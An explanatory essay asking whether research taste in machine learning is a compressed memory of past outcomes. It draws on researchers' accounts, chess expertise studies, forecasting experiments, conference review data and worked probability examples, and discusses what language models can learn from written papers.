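# Is Research Taste in Machine Learning Compressed Memory of What Worked?

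## What is research taste, and what would it mean for it to be memory?

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to choose what to work on, what to try, and what to conclude before anyone knows how those choices will turn out. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, is full of such choices. An idea can look sound on paper, take a month of work and a great deal of computing, and improve nothing. Researchers can seldom predict this from theory. People who choose well achieve much more in the same time, but they often cannot explain how they do it, which is probably why people call it "taste".

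The idea of research taste is older than machine learning. The Marginalian (2012), an online journal of essays on books, recounts how the pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge applied it to scientists in general. Beveridge thought taste was partly innate and partly trained, and he compared it with writing. Practised writers rarely check a sentence against the rules of grammar, because long training in choosing and arranging words lets them feel when it is right. If that feeling is a compressed memory of the thousands of sentences they have read and written, then a scientist's feel for an experiment may be a compressed memory of the experiments they have run, watched and read about.

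A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, including scientific papers. If a researcher's taste is mostly memory of past results, a model trained on the papers that report those results may have acquired something similar. AI companies care about the answer because they would like models to do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says people still have better taste than models, for example in picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and seeing when an approach is a dead end. It adds that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

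### What researchers mean by taste

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, defines research taste very broadly. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, uses the same definition: "the set of intuitions and good judgment" behind a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This includes choosing a project, deciding whether an odd bump in a plot is worth a week's attention, and judging whether a planned experiment will settle a question.

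Nanda regards taste as mostly learned, with some help from talent, and compares the learning to training a neural network, which starts with useless settings and improves by processing many varied examples with feedback. A young researcher learns in the same way, but from far fewer examples. Feedback on a debugging choice arrives in minutes, on a choice of experiment often within days, and on a choice of project after months or years. Nanda therefore expects tactical taste, which chooses the next experiment within a problem, to mature well before strategic taste, which chooses the problem or direction. Reading papers adds examples with little effort, but the sample is biased because researchers mostly publish what worked. Learning from a mentor is faster. Nanda advises guessing the mentor's answer before hearing it, then studying the cases where the guess was wrong.

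Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. He is also more specific about the shortage of examples. Properly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. His exercises provide more feedback, but of lower quality. For instance, a mentor scores a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or the researcher watches what happens when somebody else tries an idea the researcher had thought of but never pursued.

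The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut approaches taste through exploration, meaning activity whose purpose is to find out how the world works. He says a group's research output depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each one, and how well it chooses them. In his view, taste guides that choice and is a feel for the value of information, learned from experience in a particular domain.

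The value of information is the average amount by which a result improves the decision that follows. Suppose a group must commit its computing budget to one of two methods. Method A will add 10 points to the group's score. Method B has a 30% chance of adding 20 points and a 70% chance of adding nothing. Without more information, the group should take A, since B adds only 6 points on average. Now suppose a small experiment can reveal whether B works. Three times in ten, the group switches to B and gains 20 points. Seven times in ten, it stays with A and gains 10. The average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 points, so the experiment is worth 3 points, although it will most likely show that B fails. A second experiment that measures A's gain to another decimal place is worth nothing here, because no result would change the group's choice.

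Taste in Sourbut's sense is a feel for that figure of 3 without doing the calculation. It differs from a feel for what will work, because someone who only backed likely winners would never test method B. A researcher can estimate the 30% from the record of similar gambles, but getting from 30% to "run the small test" takes reasoning about the decision at hand. When a researcher does this reasoning deliberately, Sourbut calls it exploratory planning rather than taste.

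Attempts to measure research taste usually divide it by stage of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of machine-learning research tasks for models and human experts, defines taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two. Mahajan and colleagues sort much the same activities into tactical taste, which covers experimental design and the analysis of results, and strategic taste, which covers problem selection. They also count noticing that an anomaly deserves investigation as strategic, though in practice this happens in the middle of an experiment. These divisions are therefore only approximate.

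### The memory view, strong and weak

On the memory view, research taste is mostly a compressed version of the record of outcomes, meaning past ideas and whether each one worked. Some of this record is in people's heads, some in papers, and some in the private logs of laboratories.

John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) comes close to saying that research taste is compressed memory of what worked. Schulman developed several standard algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial, error and reward. He writes that taste in problems develops "by watching which ideas prosper and which ones are forgotten". Some ideas become building blocks for other work, while others are forgotten because they are too complicated, too fragile or too small an improvement. Much of his practical advice is about gathering more experience and then condensing it. He recommends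 joining a group that works on related topics, so that researchers learn from other people's experience as well as their own. He also recommends recording each day's ideas and results in a notebook and summarizing the entries every week or two. Schulman attributes the concentration of important work in a few groups to their density of expertise, and denies that their members are dramatically smarter than everybody else.

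In the strong form of the memory view, taste is nothing but the record. Two researchers with the same record would then make the same choices, more time to think would not improve those choices, and both would have to guess about an idea unlike anything in the record. In the weak form, taste is mostly the record, supplemented by reasoning. Researchers would differ largely because of what they have seen, but one who thought harder could still do better, especially where there is little precedent.

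Both forms need a limit on the word "memory". If it covers everything anybody ever learned, the strong form is trivially true of every skill. One example illustrates each step from a stored case to a judgement. A colleague proposes putting a hand-built edge detector in front of a neural network that classifies images.

1. Looking up a case. The researcher remembers a paper that tried this very detector and found no gain. The answer is immediate, and it exists only if somebody has already tried the idea.
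2. Comparing with the nearest case. Nobody has tried the edge detector, but the researcher remembers a hand-built texture detector that failed. The judgement now depends on a choice of what counts as similar, and a bad choice gives a bad answer.
3. Applying a rule that summarises many cases. Hand-built parts seldom help image classifiers. The researcher may have forgotten every case that went into the rule.
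4. Reasoning from a causal model, an account of why things work. A hand-built part fixes in advance something that the network could learn for itself. With millions of images the network will probably learn a better version. With two hundred medical scans it may not, and the edge detector could be worth having.

Looking up, comparing and applying a rule all draw directly on outcomes, and a defender of the strong form can accept them. The dispute is over the causal model, which also comes partly from past results but lets a researcher contradict the rule and explain why. A researcher who rejects the edge detector for the medical scans has applied the record, while one who accepts it has, rightly or wrongly, gone beyond it.

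Practitioners' testimony favours the weak form. Nanda remarks that taste often carries over poorly from other fields, and Sourbut that experts who contribute to a new area have almost always gained some depth in it first. If taste were a general reasoning ability, it ought to transfer better. But Sourbut also thinks that broad principles of exploration transfer, and that people differ in how readily they gain taste from experience. Neither observation fits the claim that taste is only a record of what worked. In Nanda's account, explicit concepts support or override gut feeling. These are researchers' impressions of themselves and their colleagues. Psychologists have studied experts in other fields more systematically.

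Schulman's account of his doctoral work shows how hard it is to separate the ingredients of research taste in a real case. He wanted a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run. While he was getting his first results, DeepMind presented a program that learned Atari games by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each available action will bring. Many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning. Schulman had already explored it for his own problem and judged it a bad fit, so he carried on with policy gradient methods, which adjust the program's behaviour directly, and these led to his best-known algorithms. Memory explains that decision well, because he relied on his own experience with Q-learning instead of following the fashion. But he says he first chose policy gradients because they seemed the easiest to understand and analyse mathematically and suited his strength in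 optimisation, which are reasons that a list of past successes would not contain.

Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher whom Olah quotes, says that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. If taste is only a record that a community shares, its members will agree about which ideas are bad, and sometimes they will all be wrong. Olah sees a good deal of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas stayed useless have less reason to tell the story. He also suggests that a researcher's taste owes a lot to the small cluster of collaborators and advisers around them, and he asks readers to list the ways that cluster has been wrong in recent years.

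### How a compressed record can judge a new idea

Much of the memory view depends on the word "compressed," and an invented record of 20 past ideas shows why. Ten of the ideas simplified an existing system, and 8 of those worked. The other ten added hand-designed parts, and 2 of those worked. Writing 1 for each success and 0 for each failure takes one binary digit, or bit, per idea, so storing all the outcomes takes 20 bits. Half the ideas worked, so there is no reason to give either symbol a shorter code.

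Now add a rule: simplifying works, and hand-designed parts do not. The rule fits 16 of the 20 ideas. An efficient code gives expected outcomes short symbols and surprises long ones. Information theory puts the ideal length for an event of probability p at log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome that fits the rule has probability 0.8 and costs about 0.32 bits; a surprise has probability 0.2 and costs about 2.32 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because a code can pack many outcomes into one string.) The total is

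16 × 0.32 + 4 × 2.32 ≈ 14.4 bits,

plus the cost of stating the rule.

On 20 cases, the rule saves about 5.6 bits, but stating the rule can take more than that. Suppose a researcher could have noticed any of 50 features of an idea, such as whether it simplifies, whether it comes from physics, or whether it has a catchy name. Naming one of the 50 takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and recording whether the feature helps or hurts takes one more. The rule therefore takes about 6.6 bits to state, which is more than it saves. On 200 cases with the same proportions, it would save about 56 bits, far more than the 6.6 needed to state it.

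This bookkeeping guards against mistaking luck for a real pattern. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and happens to divide the 20 ideas ten and ten. It will still show a split of 8 against 2, or a sharper one, in about 2.3% of cases. Somebody who checks 50 such features, each independent of the others, has roughly a 69% chance of finding at least one split that sharp. At Olah's rate of a few verdicts a year, say three, one person would need almost seven years to collect even 20 outcomes. Personal experience therefore provides very little evidence for strategic taste, so if the memory view is right, most of the record behind that taste must come from papers, colleagues and mentors.

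The rule helps predict whether a 21st idea will work, which a list of outcomes does not. Somebody who has only the list knows that half of past ideas worked, so their guess would be right about half the time. Somebody who has the rule checks whether the idea simplifies, and is right 80% of the time if new ideas behave like the old ones. The 80% is a little generous, since it comes from ten cases of each kind. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for small samples, gives (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%, which is still better than chance. The same regularity allows both prediction and compression, so a condensed memory can pass for judgement, and arguably is judgement.

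A researcher who remembers the rule but forgets the cases loses the four exceptions. This is lossy compression, which keeps the general shape and discards detail. The exceptions were probably the most instructive part of the record, because building a causal model starts with questions about them, such as what the two hand-designed parts that worked had in common.

### When the field moves

The 80% figure depended on new ideas behaving like the old ones. If half of all new ideas still succeed but simplifying no longer makes a difference, the old rule is right 50% of the time. If the pattern reverses, so that 8 in 10 hand-designed additions work and only 2 in 10 simplifications do, the old rule is right 20% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The code built on the old rule also becomes less efficient. The table gives the average number of bits it uses to store each new outcome,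 compared with 1 bit for a plain list.

| What happens in the field | Accuracy of the old rule | Bits per new idea with the old code |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern holds | 80% | 0.72 |
| The feature stops mattering | 50% | 1.32 |
| The pattern reverses | 20% | 1.92 |

Sourbut calls this loss the depreciation of taste. He treats taste as a stock of capital that researchers build up through experience and that loses value as the field moves away from the cases they learned it on. An individual's taste also declines as they age or turn to other things. The loss is slow in a steady field, but he thinks it can be very rapid in AI, which makes it important to keep gaining new taste. He argues that training a model on every textbook and every expert interview would likewise give its taste a one-time boost that would fade, though he leaves open how quickly. Mahajan and colleagues also list as an open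 question whether models' taste generalises or depreciates as fields evolve.

A rule can also become less useful because people have followed it successfully. If simplifying works, people simplify, and after some years the superfluous parts are gone and removing another is more likely to hurt. A causal model should stay useful longer than a bare rule because it includes the conditions under which the rule applies. Someone who believes that learned parts beat hand-built ones when data is plentiful will reconsider hand-built parts on learning that data has become scarce. Schulman encourages this kind of thinking when he tells readers to consider when empirical results transfer and which lines of work will make others obsolete.

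### Judging ideas and producing them

So far the researcher in the example has only judged other people's ideas. Sourbut distinguishes this from producing ideas by comparing a food critic, who must tell good recipes from bad ones, with a chef, who must come up with good ones. Together, the two can refine a recipe into one that neither would have reached alone.

How useful a critic's judgment is depends heavily on the source of the ideas. If a critic judges both good and bad ideas correctly 80% of the time, and 5 out of 100 ideas are good, the critic will on average accept 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones. About 17% of the accepted ideas are then good, which is better than 5% but still a poor basis for spending a month on one. If half the ideas from the source are good, 80% of those the same critic accepts will be good.

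The memory view fits the critic more easily than the chef. A record of outcomes is a list of ideas with verdicts attached, and the 20-idea example involved learning to attach verdicts to new ideas. The record gives less direct guidance on how to come up with an idea. A researcher can vary and recombine its entries, which may help a lot, since much good work arranges familiar parts in a new way. Schulman notes that the celebrated 2012 paper on image recognition by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no radically new algorithmic components and combined many small improvements. But a model could be a good critic and a mediocre chef, or the reverse, so a result about one ability is weak evidence about the other. Mahajan and colleagues tested models as critics by having them choose between pairs of project ideas, whereas TasteVal requires the model to propose the experiments itself.

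### How a language model acquires a record of outcomes

In the main phase of its training, a language model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation a little more probable. It repeats this across a vast quantity of text. Suppose one sentence reads "Removing the module improved accuracy by two points." The model can assign a high probability to "improved" and a low one to "reduced" only if its weights reflect something about how such removals usually turn out. Training leaves a trace of the outcome in the weights because it helps with prediction, without anyone entering it in a database.

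Papers report outcomes directly, but a model also learns much of the record indirectly, from which methods later papers start from, which settings programmers choose as defaults in popular software, and which ideas people stop mentioning. The weights cannot hold all of the training text, so they keep an approximation of it. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* uses this to explain why language models can recall specific facts from specific web pages and also answer questions that appear nowhere in their training text. In the 20-idea example, a model may hold both some of the individual outcomes and the rule.

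The model's record has the same gaps as the written record, which leaves out failed experiments that nobody wrote up and most of the private logs of companies. Sourbut adds that people usually learn more from trying research than from reading or talking about it, and he suspects that language conveys only part of what an experimenter learns. Further training can fill some of these gaps if the model runs experiments and its developers train it on the results.

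The written record also shows how past ideas turned out. In 2017, researchers proposed the transformer, a network design that dropped the step-by-step processing then standard for language. For a few months, it was unclear whether this was a good idea. A model trained on text from the 2020s has seen thousands of papers that build on the transformer, so if someone describes the design and asks whether it is promising, the model will answer yes. That answer relies on hindsight, which is knowledge from later writing that a method worked. Answering a test question from stored knowledge of the answer, without judging the idea, is recall. Recall and judgement can produce the same answer, which makes tests on published methods difficult to interpret.

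A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text. The model cannot remember an idea first published after that date, though it can look the idea up if it has web access. A post-cutoff test uses only ideas or results from after the cutoff. A reader of TastyBench proposed giving a model a summary of a subfield as it stood at the cutoff, having it suggest about five research topics, and comparing them with what people published in the following months. The reader's example was DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean maliciously altered pictures before a classifier processes them. A model with a cutoff just after DiffPure would have to suggest a way round it, and the test would compare the suggestion with DiffAttack, a later method built for that purpose. Mahajan and colleagues found the proposal interesting but objected that it treats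 whatever the field went on to do as the right answer.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a test's answers, or strong hints to them. Hints are harder to rule out, because a new problem's solution can be a small variation on a published one. Jaffe and Sherburn count a task as uncontaminated only if no solution to it exists online and naively applying solutions to similar problems doesn't earn a high score. A model then can't look up the answer, and the nearest case is a poor guide, but a model that has distilled a good general rule from the literature can still use it. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks private, since anything they posted online could end up in the next model's training data.

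## Is expert judgement in people mostly remembered cases?

The best-known evidence for the memory view comes from chess. In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared the thinking of masters and weaker players. Masters examined about as many moves as the others and looked about as far ahead, but they examined better moves. In a memory test, masters who saw a position for five seconds could rebuild it almost perfectly, while weaker players could not.

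Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw positions from real games for five seconds each and tried to rebuild them on an empty board. In middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. On nine further positions, chosen so that no exchange of pieces was under way, the scores were 81%, 49% and 33%. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

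So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everybody can hold only about five items in mind for a few seconds, but a master's items are chunks, or familiar groups of four or five pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Random boards contain few such groups.

The chess master recognised four of the nine extra positions as games he knew, each within a second. He rebuilt those four from memory only slightly more accurately than the other five (83% against 79%). Remembering the particular game added little to knowing the patterns, so his memory was compressed.

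Chess experts recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, though textbooks long repeated that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random positions and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. On random boards, players recall roughly one more piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, compared with about five more on real positions. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games. Gobet and Simon argue that the finding supports the chunk theory, because somebody who knows many more patterns will find more of them on a random board by chance. Their computer simulation, which learned chunks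 from real positions, also recalled random positions better as its store of chunks grew.

Herbert Simon, who worked on both papers, concluded more generally that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

This comes close to the strong form of the memory view, but the chess experiments do not establish it. They measured how well people remember positions, which is a different task from choosing a good move, even if the two abilities go together. Gary Klein's research on fire commanders suggests that experts also use mental simulation. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein had expected them to compare two, and it came to mind because the fire resembled others they had known. They then imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if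 they foresaw trouble, and dropped it for another if they couldn't fix it. This fits the weak form better, because recognition produced the option but testing it required some understanding of how fires behave.

### When experience produces good judgement

Klein, who had long admired expert intuition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing where it fails, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have seen enough cases, with good feedback, to learn them.

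The regularity can be statistical, as in poker, where a skilled player finds good bets more often even though some of them lose. Stock picking lacks this regularity, since any useful public information should already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and chess players but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Shanteau also thought that expertise develops more easily when the thing people judge stays the same, which machine learning does not.

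Tactical taste has a fair chance of meeting both conditions, since small experiments give quick feedback and many of the cues are regular. For example, when a training run's error suddenly shoots up, the step size is often too large. The human experts in TasteVal make tactical judgements when they choose experiments within a set task.

Strategic taste does much worse. Verdicts on a choice of problem are slow and few, and they depend on what other groups do and what hardware becomes available. Suppose a researcher's choices succeed 60% of the time, while choices made by coin toss would succeed 50% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 150 verdicts, using a test that a coin-tosser passes 5% of the time and this researcher passes 80% of the time. Collecting them takes about a year at three verdicts a week, but 50 years at three a year. The same arithmetic limits learning, because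 a researcher has to detect a similar difference to find out whether a habit in choosing problems is any good.

The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he spread the disease because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Something milder may happen in research. If a famous scientist backs a direction, good students and a lot of computing follow, and the direction may succeed partly for that reason, but the scientist remembers having predicted correctly.

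Experts cannot easily tell which of their intuitions to trust, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each one, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He and Klein expect most professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. A machine-learning researcher could therefore have excellent tactical taste and poor strategic taste, and be equally confident in both.

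### How well researchers predict results

If experts carry a useful record of outcomes, they should be able to forecast new ones. The economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 different incentives, such as a bonus for every 100 points or a comparison with other people's scores. They then showed academic economists and psychologists the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 314 experts they approached, 208 completed all the forecasts.

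The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Individuals did much worse, and the average beat 96% of them. Averaging just five people's forecasts brought a large improvement. One explanation is that each expert remembers a small, noisy sample of past cases, and the group as a whole remembers them more accurately.

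But professors with more citations were no more accurate, and neither were people who had worked on the particular topic. DellaVigna and Pope also put the questions to students and workers from the same online platform. These non-experts were further off in absolute terms, mostly because they misjudged the general level of effort, but they ranked the incentives as well as the experts did. An individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, that amounts to picking the better of two incentives about 64% of the time. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average.

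The task probably favoured the non-experts. Everybody has been paid, bored or spurred on by a rival, so economists were not the only ones with relevant memories. By contrast, few people outside machine learning have any feel for whether a new way of normalising a network's signals will help. The experts also spent only a few minutes on their forecasts, whereas researchers often think for much longer before committing themselves. Still, the experts with the longest records did no better than their juniors, which is awkward for the memory view. The experts had expected the highly cited among them to do better.

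Researchers have also forecast the results of replication projects, in which scientists repeat a published experiment, usually with more participants, to see whether the effect reappears. Before the results arrive, other researchers trade contracts that pay out if it does, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects in psychology, economics and the wider social sciences, covering 103 findings. The final prices pointed to the right outcome 73% of the time, and a simple survey of the same traders did so 66% of the time. About half the findings replicated, so always predicting the same outcome would have been right about 50% of the time. Researchers clearly know something about which findings in their field are likely to replicate.

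Experts may know less about experiments of a new kind. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, ran markets and surveys on 22 hypotheses, drawn from established theories, that another team was about to test with a new design, an online game about group innovation. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, put the accuracy of both the markets and the surveys at 50%. The sample is small, but if the traders' true accuracy had been 73% and the 22 outcomes were independent, they would have scored 50% or less only about one time in 50. The outcomes came from a single experiment, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

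We would expect this pattern if much of the forecasters' skill depends on having seen the case before. A published finding comes with a sample size, a measure of statistical strength and often a reputation, all of which a new design lacks. Marcoci and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which laypeople and first-year students judged 27 published findings from short descriptions. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told plainly how strong the original evidence was. Some of what looks like expertise in such forecasts may therefore come from information that anyone can read.

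Marcoci and colleagues compared experienced reviewers of research claims with beginners on early papers about the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams then repeated 29 of the studies with enough data for a fair test. The experienced groups classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%, but a finer measure of accuracy showed no significant difference between them. Both groups did somewhat better than chance.

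Most of this evidence comes from the social sciences, where effects are often small and human behaviour varies. Machine learning experiments are faster and more repeatable, which ought to make forecasting easier but doesn't guarantee it. Experts in natural language processing were right only 48.9% of the time when asked which of two research ideas would score higher.

### What reviewers recognise

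Machine-learning conferences provide a larger test of expert judgement. Reviewers read a paper, including its results, and judge whether to accept it. The chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, have twice sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, both committees reached decisions on 166 papers. They disagreed on 43 (25.9%), and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

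*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat of the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, so shared judgement removed only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. They agreed even less about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for prominent presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that two committees at ICLR, another large conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement, since with the usual number of reviewers it gave a lower figure than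 NeurIPS measured in 2021.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, point out that agreement would not prove that reviewers were right. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) therefore compares the reviewers' scores with the number of citations, on a logarithmic scale, that the papers received in the following seven years.

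| Papers | Score that reviewers gave | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 414 accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's own confidence | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected, traced to later versions | Quality | 0.22 |

Reviewers' quality scores weakly predicted the later influence of rejected papers and told readers almost nothing about that of accepted ones. The correlation for rejected papers, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their citations. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers did a little better when asked about impact directly. Their confidence was the best predictor, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that it reflects how clearly a paper is written.

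Some of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers could be statistical. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one variable barely changes. Citations are also a rough measure of worth, and the reviewers were judging rigour and originality as well as influence. But memory is also a plausible explanation. Mistakes tend to repeat, so someone who has read hundreds of papers will recognise a weak baseline or a missing control. A paper may be influential because of something earlier papers lacked, in which case memory helps less.

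Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a statistical model to the 2014 scores. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, they attributed about half of the remaining variation to the reviewers' shared opinion of each paper and half to individual opinion. On the memory view, individual opinions differ because reviewers have read different papers and run different experiments, but the differences could equally be noise.

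Authors also had trouble judging their own work. In 2021, they typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

A study of clinicians suggests that inconsistency is a large part of the problem. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own rules consistently. If researchers are similarly inconsistent, their individual forecasts understate how much useful experience they have.

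### When memory gets in the way

Experience can also make people worse at solving a problem. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. The psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments on this effect in 2008. They gave strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar one that took three moves. Many players found the familiar mate but missed the shorter one. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move mate.

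The chess players said they were still searching for a better solution, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. The familiar solution cut experts' performance to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

This supports the memory view as a description of how experts think, since the first idea came from a stored pattern. But it counts against the idea that a good record is all a person needs, because good judgement in that position required setting the record aside. A defender of the strong form could reply that the players had too few patterns. There is some support for this, because the strongest players in the experiments were the least affected, but the results don't show whether those players knew more patterns or were better at doubting the first one.

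In research the familiar solution is often a popular method. Everyone who learned from the same papers will think of it first, so the whole field can end up considering the same few ideas. This may be part of what Szegedy was complaining about when he said his best work began as ideas that others dismissed.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper and later the GPT-3 paper, describes taste almost as the ability to resist evidence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 what research taste is, he said he looks for beauty, simplicity and a correct inspiration from the brain. For example, he thinks the brain's many neurons probably matter but its folds probably don't. When all of these agree, he has a "top-down belief" that keeps him going when experiments contradict him. Without such a belief, he said, a researcher can't tell whether an experiment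 failed because the idea is wrong or because the program has a bug.

His argument about bugs is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of an idea. If the idea is right, an experiment will still fail 40% of the time because of bugs and bad settings. If it's wrong, the experiment will fail 95% of the time. After one failure, the researcher should be

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 63%

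sure, and it makes sense to look for the bug. Somebody who started at 30% should now be at about 15% and will probably move on. Both have treated the evidence correctly. But after three independent failures the first researcher should be down to about 23%, so strong belief justifies patience for only so long. It also has to be correct in the first place.

It is hard to say whether that first 80% comes from memory. The brain is a remembered case, the one learning machine known to work before artificial ones did. But deciding that its neurons matter and its folds don't takes a causal model, which no list of past papers would have supplied in the early days of neural networks. Taken at face value, Sutskever's account fits the weak form of the memory view much better than the strong one.

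Taking it at face value invites the survivorship bias that Olah warned of. Imagine that 1,000 researchers each cling to an unpopular idea through years of bad results, and that 20 of the ideas turn out to be right. All 1,000 could truthfully say that conviction carried them through, but few of the 980 who were wrong will be invited onto podcasts to say it. Sutskever's examples, such as the artificial neuron and learning from experience, are all brain-inspired ideas that worked. To judge whether conviction is a sign of good taste, we would also need to know how many equally elegant, brain-inspired ideas failed, and no one keeps a list of those. Kahneman and Klein make a similar complaint about business books that celebrate leaders for following their gut, since many of those successes owe more to luck than to intuition.

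The same filter works on a single person's memory. *Post-science*, a scientist's essay on a Springer Nature website, describes intuition as "accumulated learning compressed into rapid inference", which is the memory view. Its evidence is that the author's hunches repeatedly proved right during a doctorate. The author concedes that intuition can be wrong, but doesn't say how many hunches failed.

Luck is a weaker explanation for Sutskever's success than for that of someone who has succeeded once, because he has had several successes. But they weren't independent, since one famous result brings a researcher better colleagues, more computing power and more people willing to try the next idea. His record is evidence that he has unusual judgement, though it doesn't show that trusting beauty over data is the reason.

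### What people know that papers leave out

Chess masters build their store of patterns from games, which anyone can buy in a book, but much of a researcher's experience isn't available in that form. The philosopher and former chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people can recognise an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers but can't explain how. He called this tacit knowledge and thought scientific skill depends on it.

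Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone who had learned from the literature on adults would have misread them. The researchers then turned the list into a training course for new nurses.

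Polanyi's argument is compatible with the memory view of human experts, since the nurses had learned their signs from past cases. But it weakens the case that a model could acquire the same memory by reading. If some of what experts have learned is never published, a model can read everything published and still miss it. The nurses also show that interviewing experts can make their tacit knowledge explicit.

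Failures are probably the largest omission. Researchers seldom publish experiments that didn't work, but they remember them, along with failures they heard about from colleagues. Leaving out failures affects the success rates a reader would infer. Suppose researchers try 100 tweaks and 100 redesigns, and publish nine out of ten successes and one out of ten failures.

| Kind of idea | Ideas that worked | Published successes | Published failures | Success rate in print |
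|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweaks | 20 of 100 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Redesigns | 40 of 100 | 36 | 6 | 86% |

A reader of these papers would correctly conclude that redesigns work more often than tweaks, but would badly overestimate how often either works. Reading more papers of the same sort wouldn't help. If tweaks are also so fashionable that hardly anyone reports a failed one, the reader can get the ranking wrong too. With two published failures instead of eight, the published success rate of tweaks rises to 90%, above that of redesigns.

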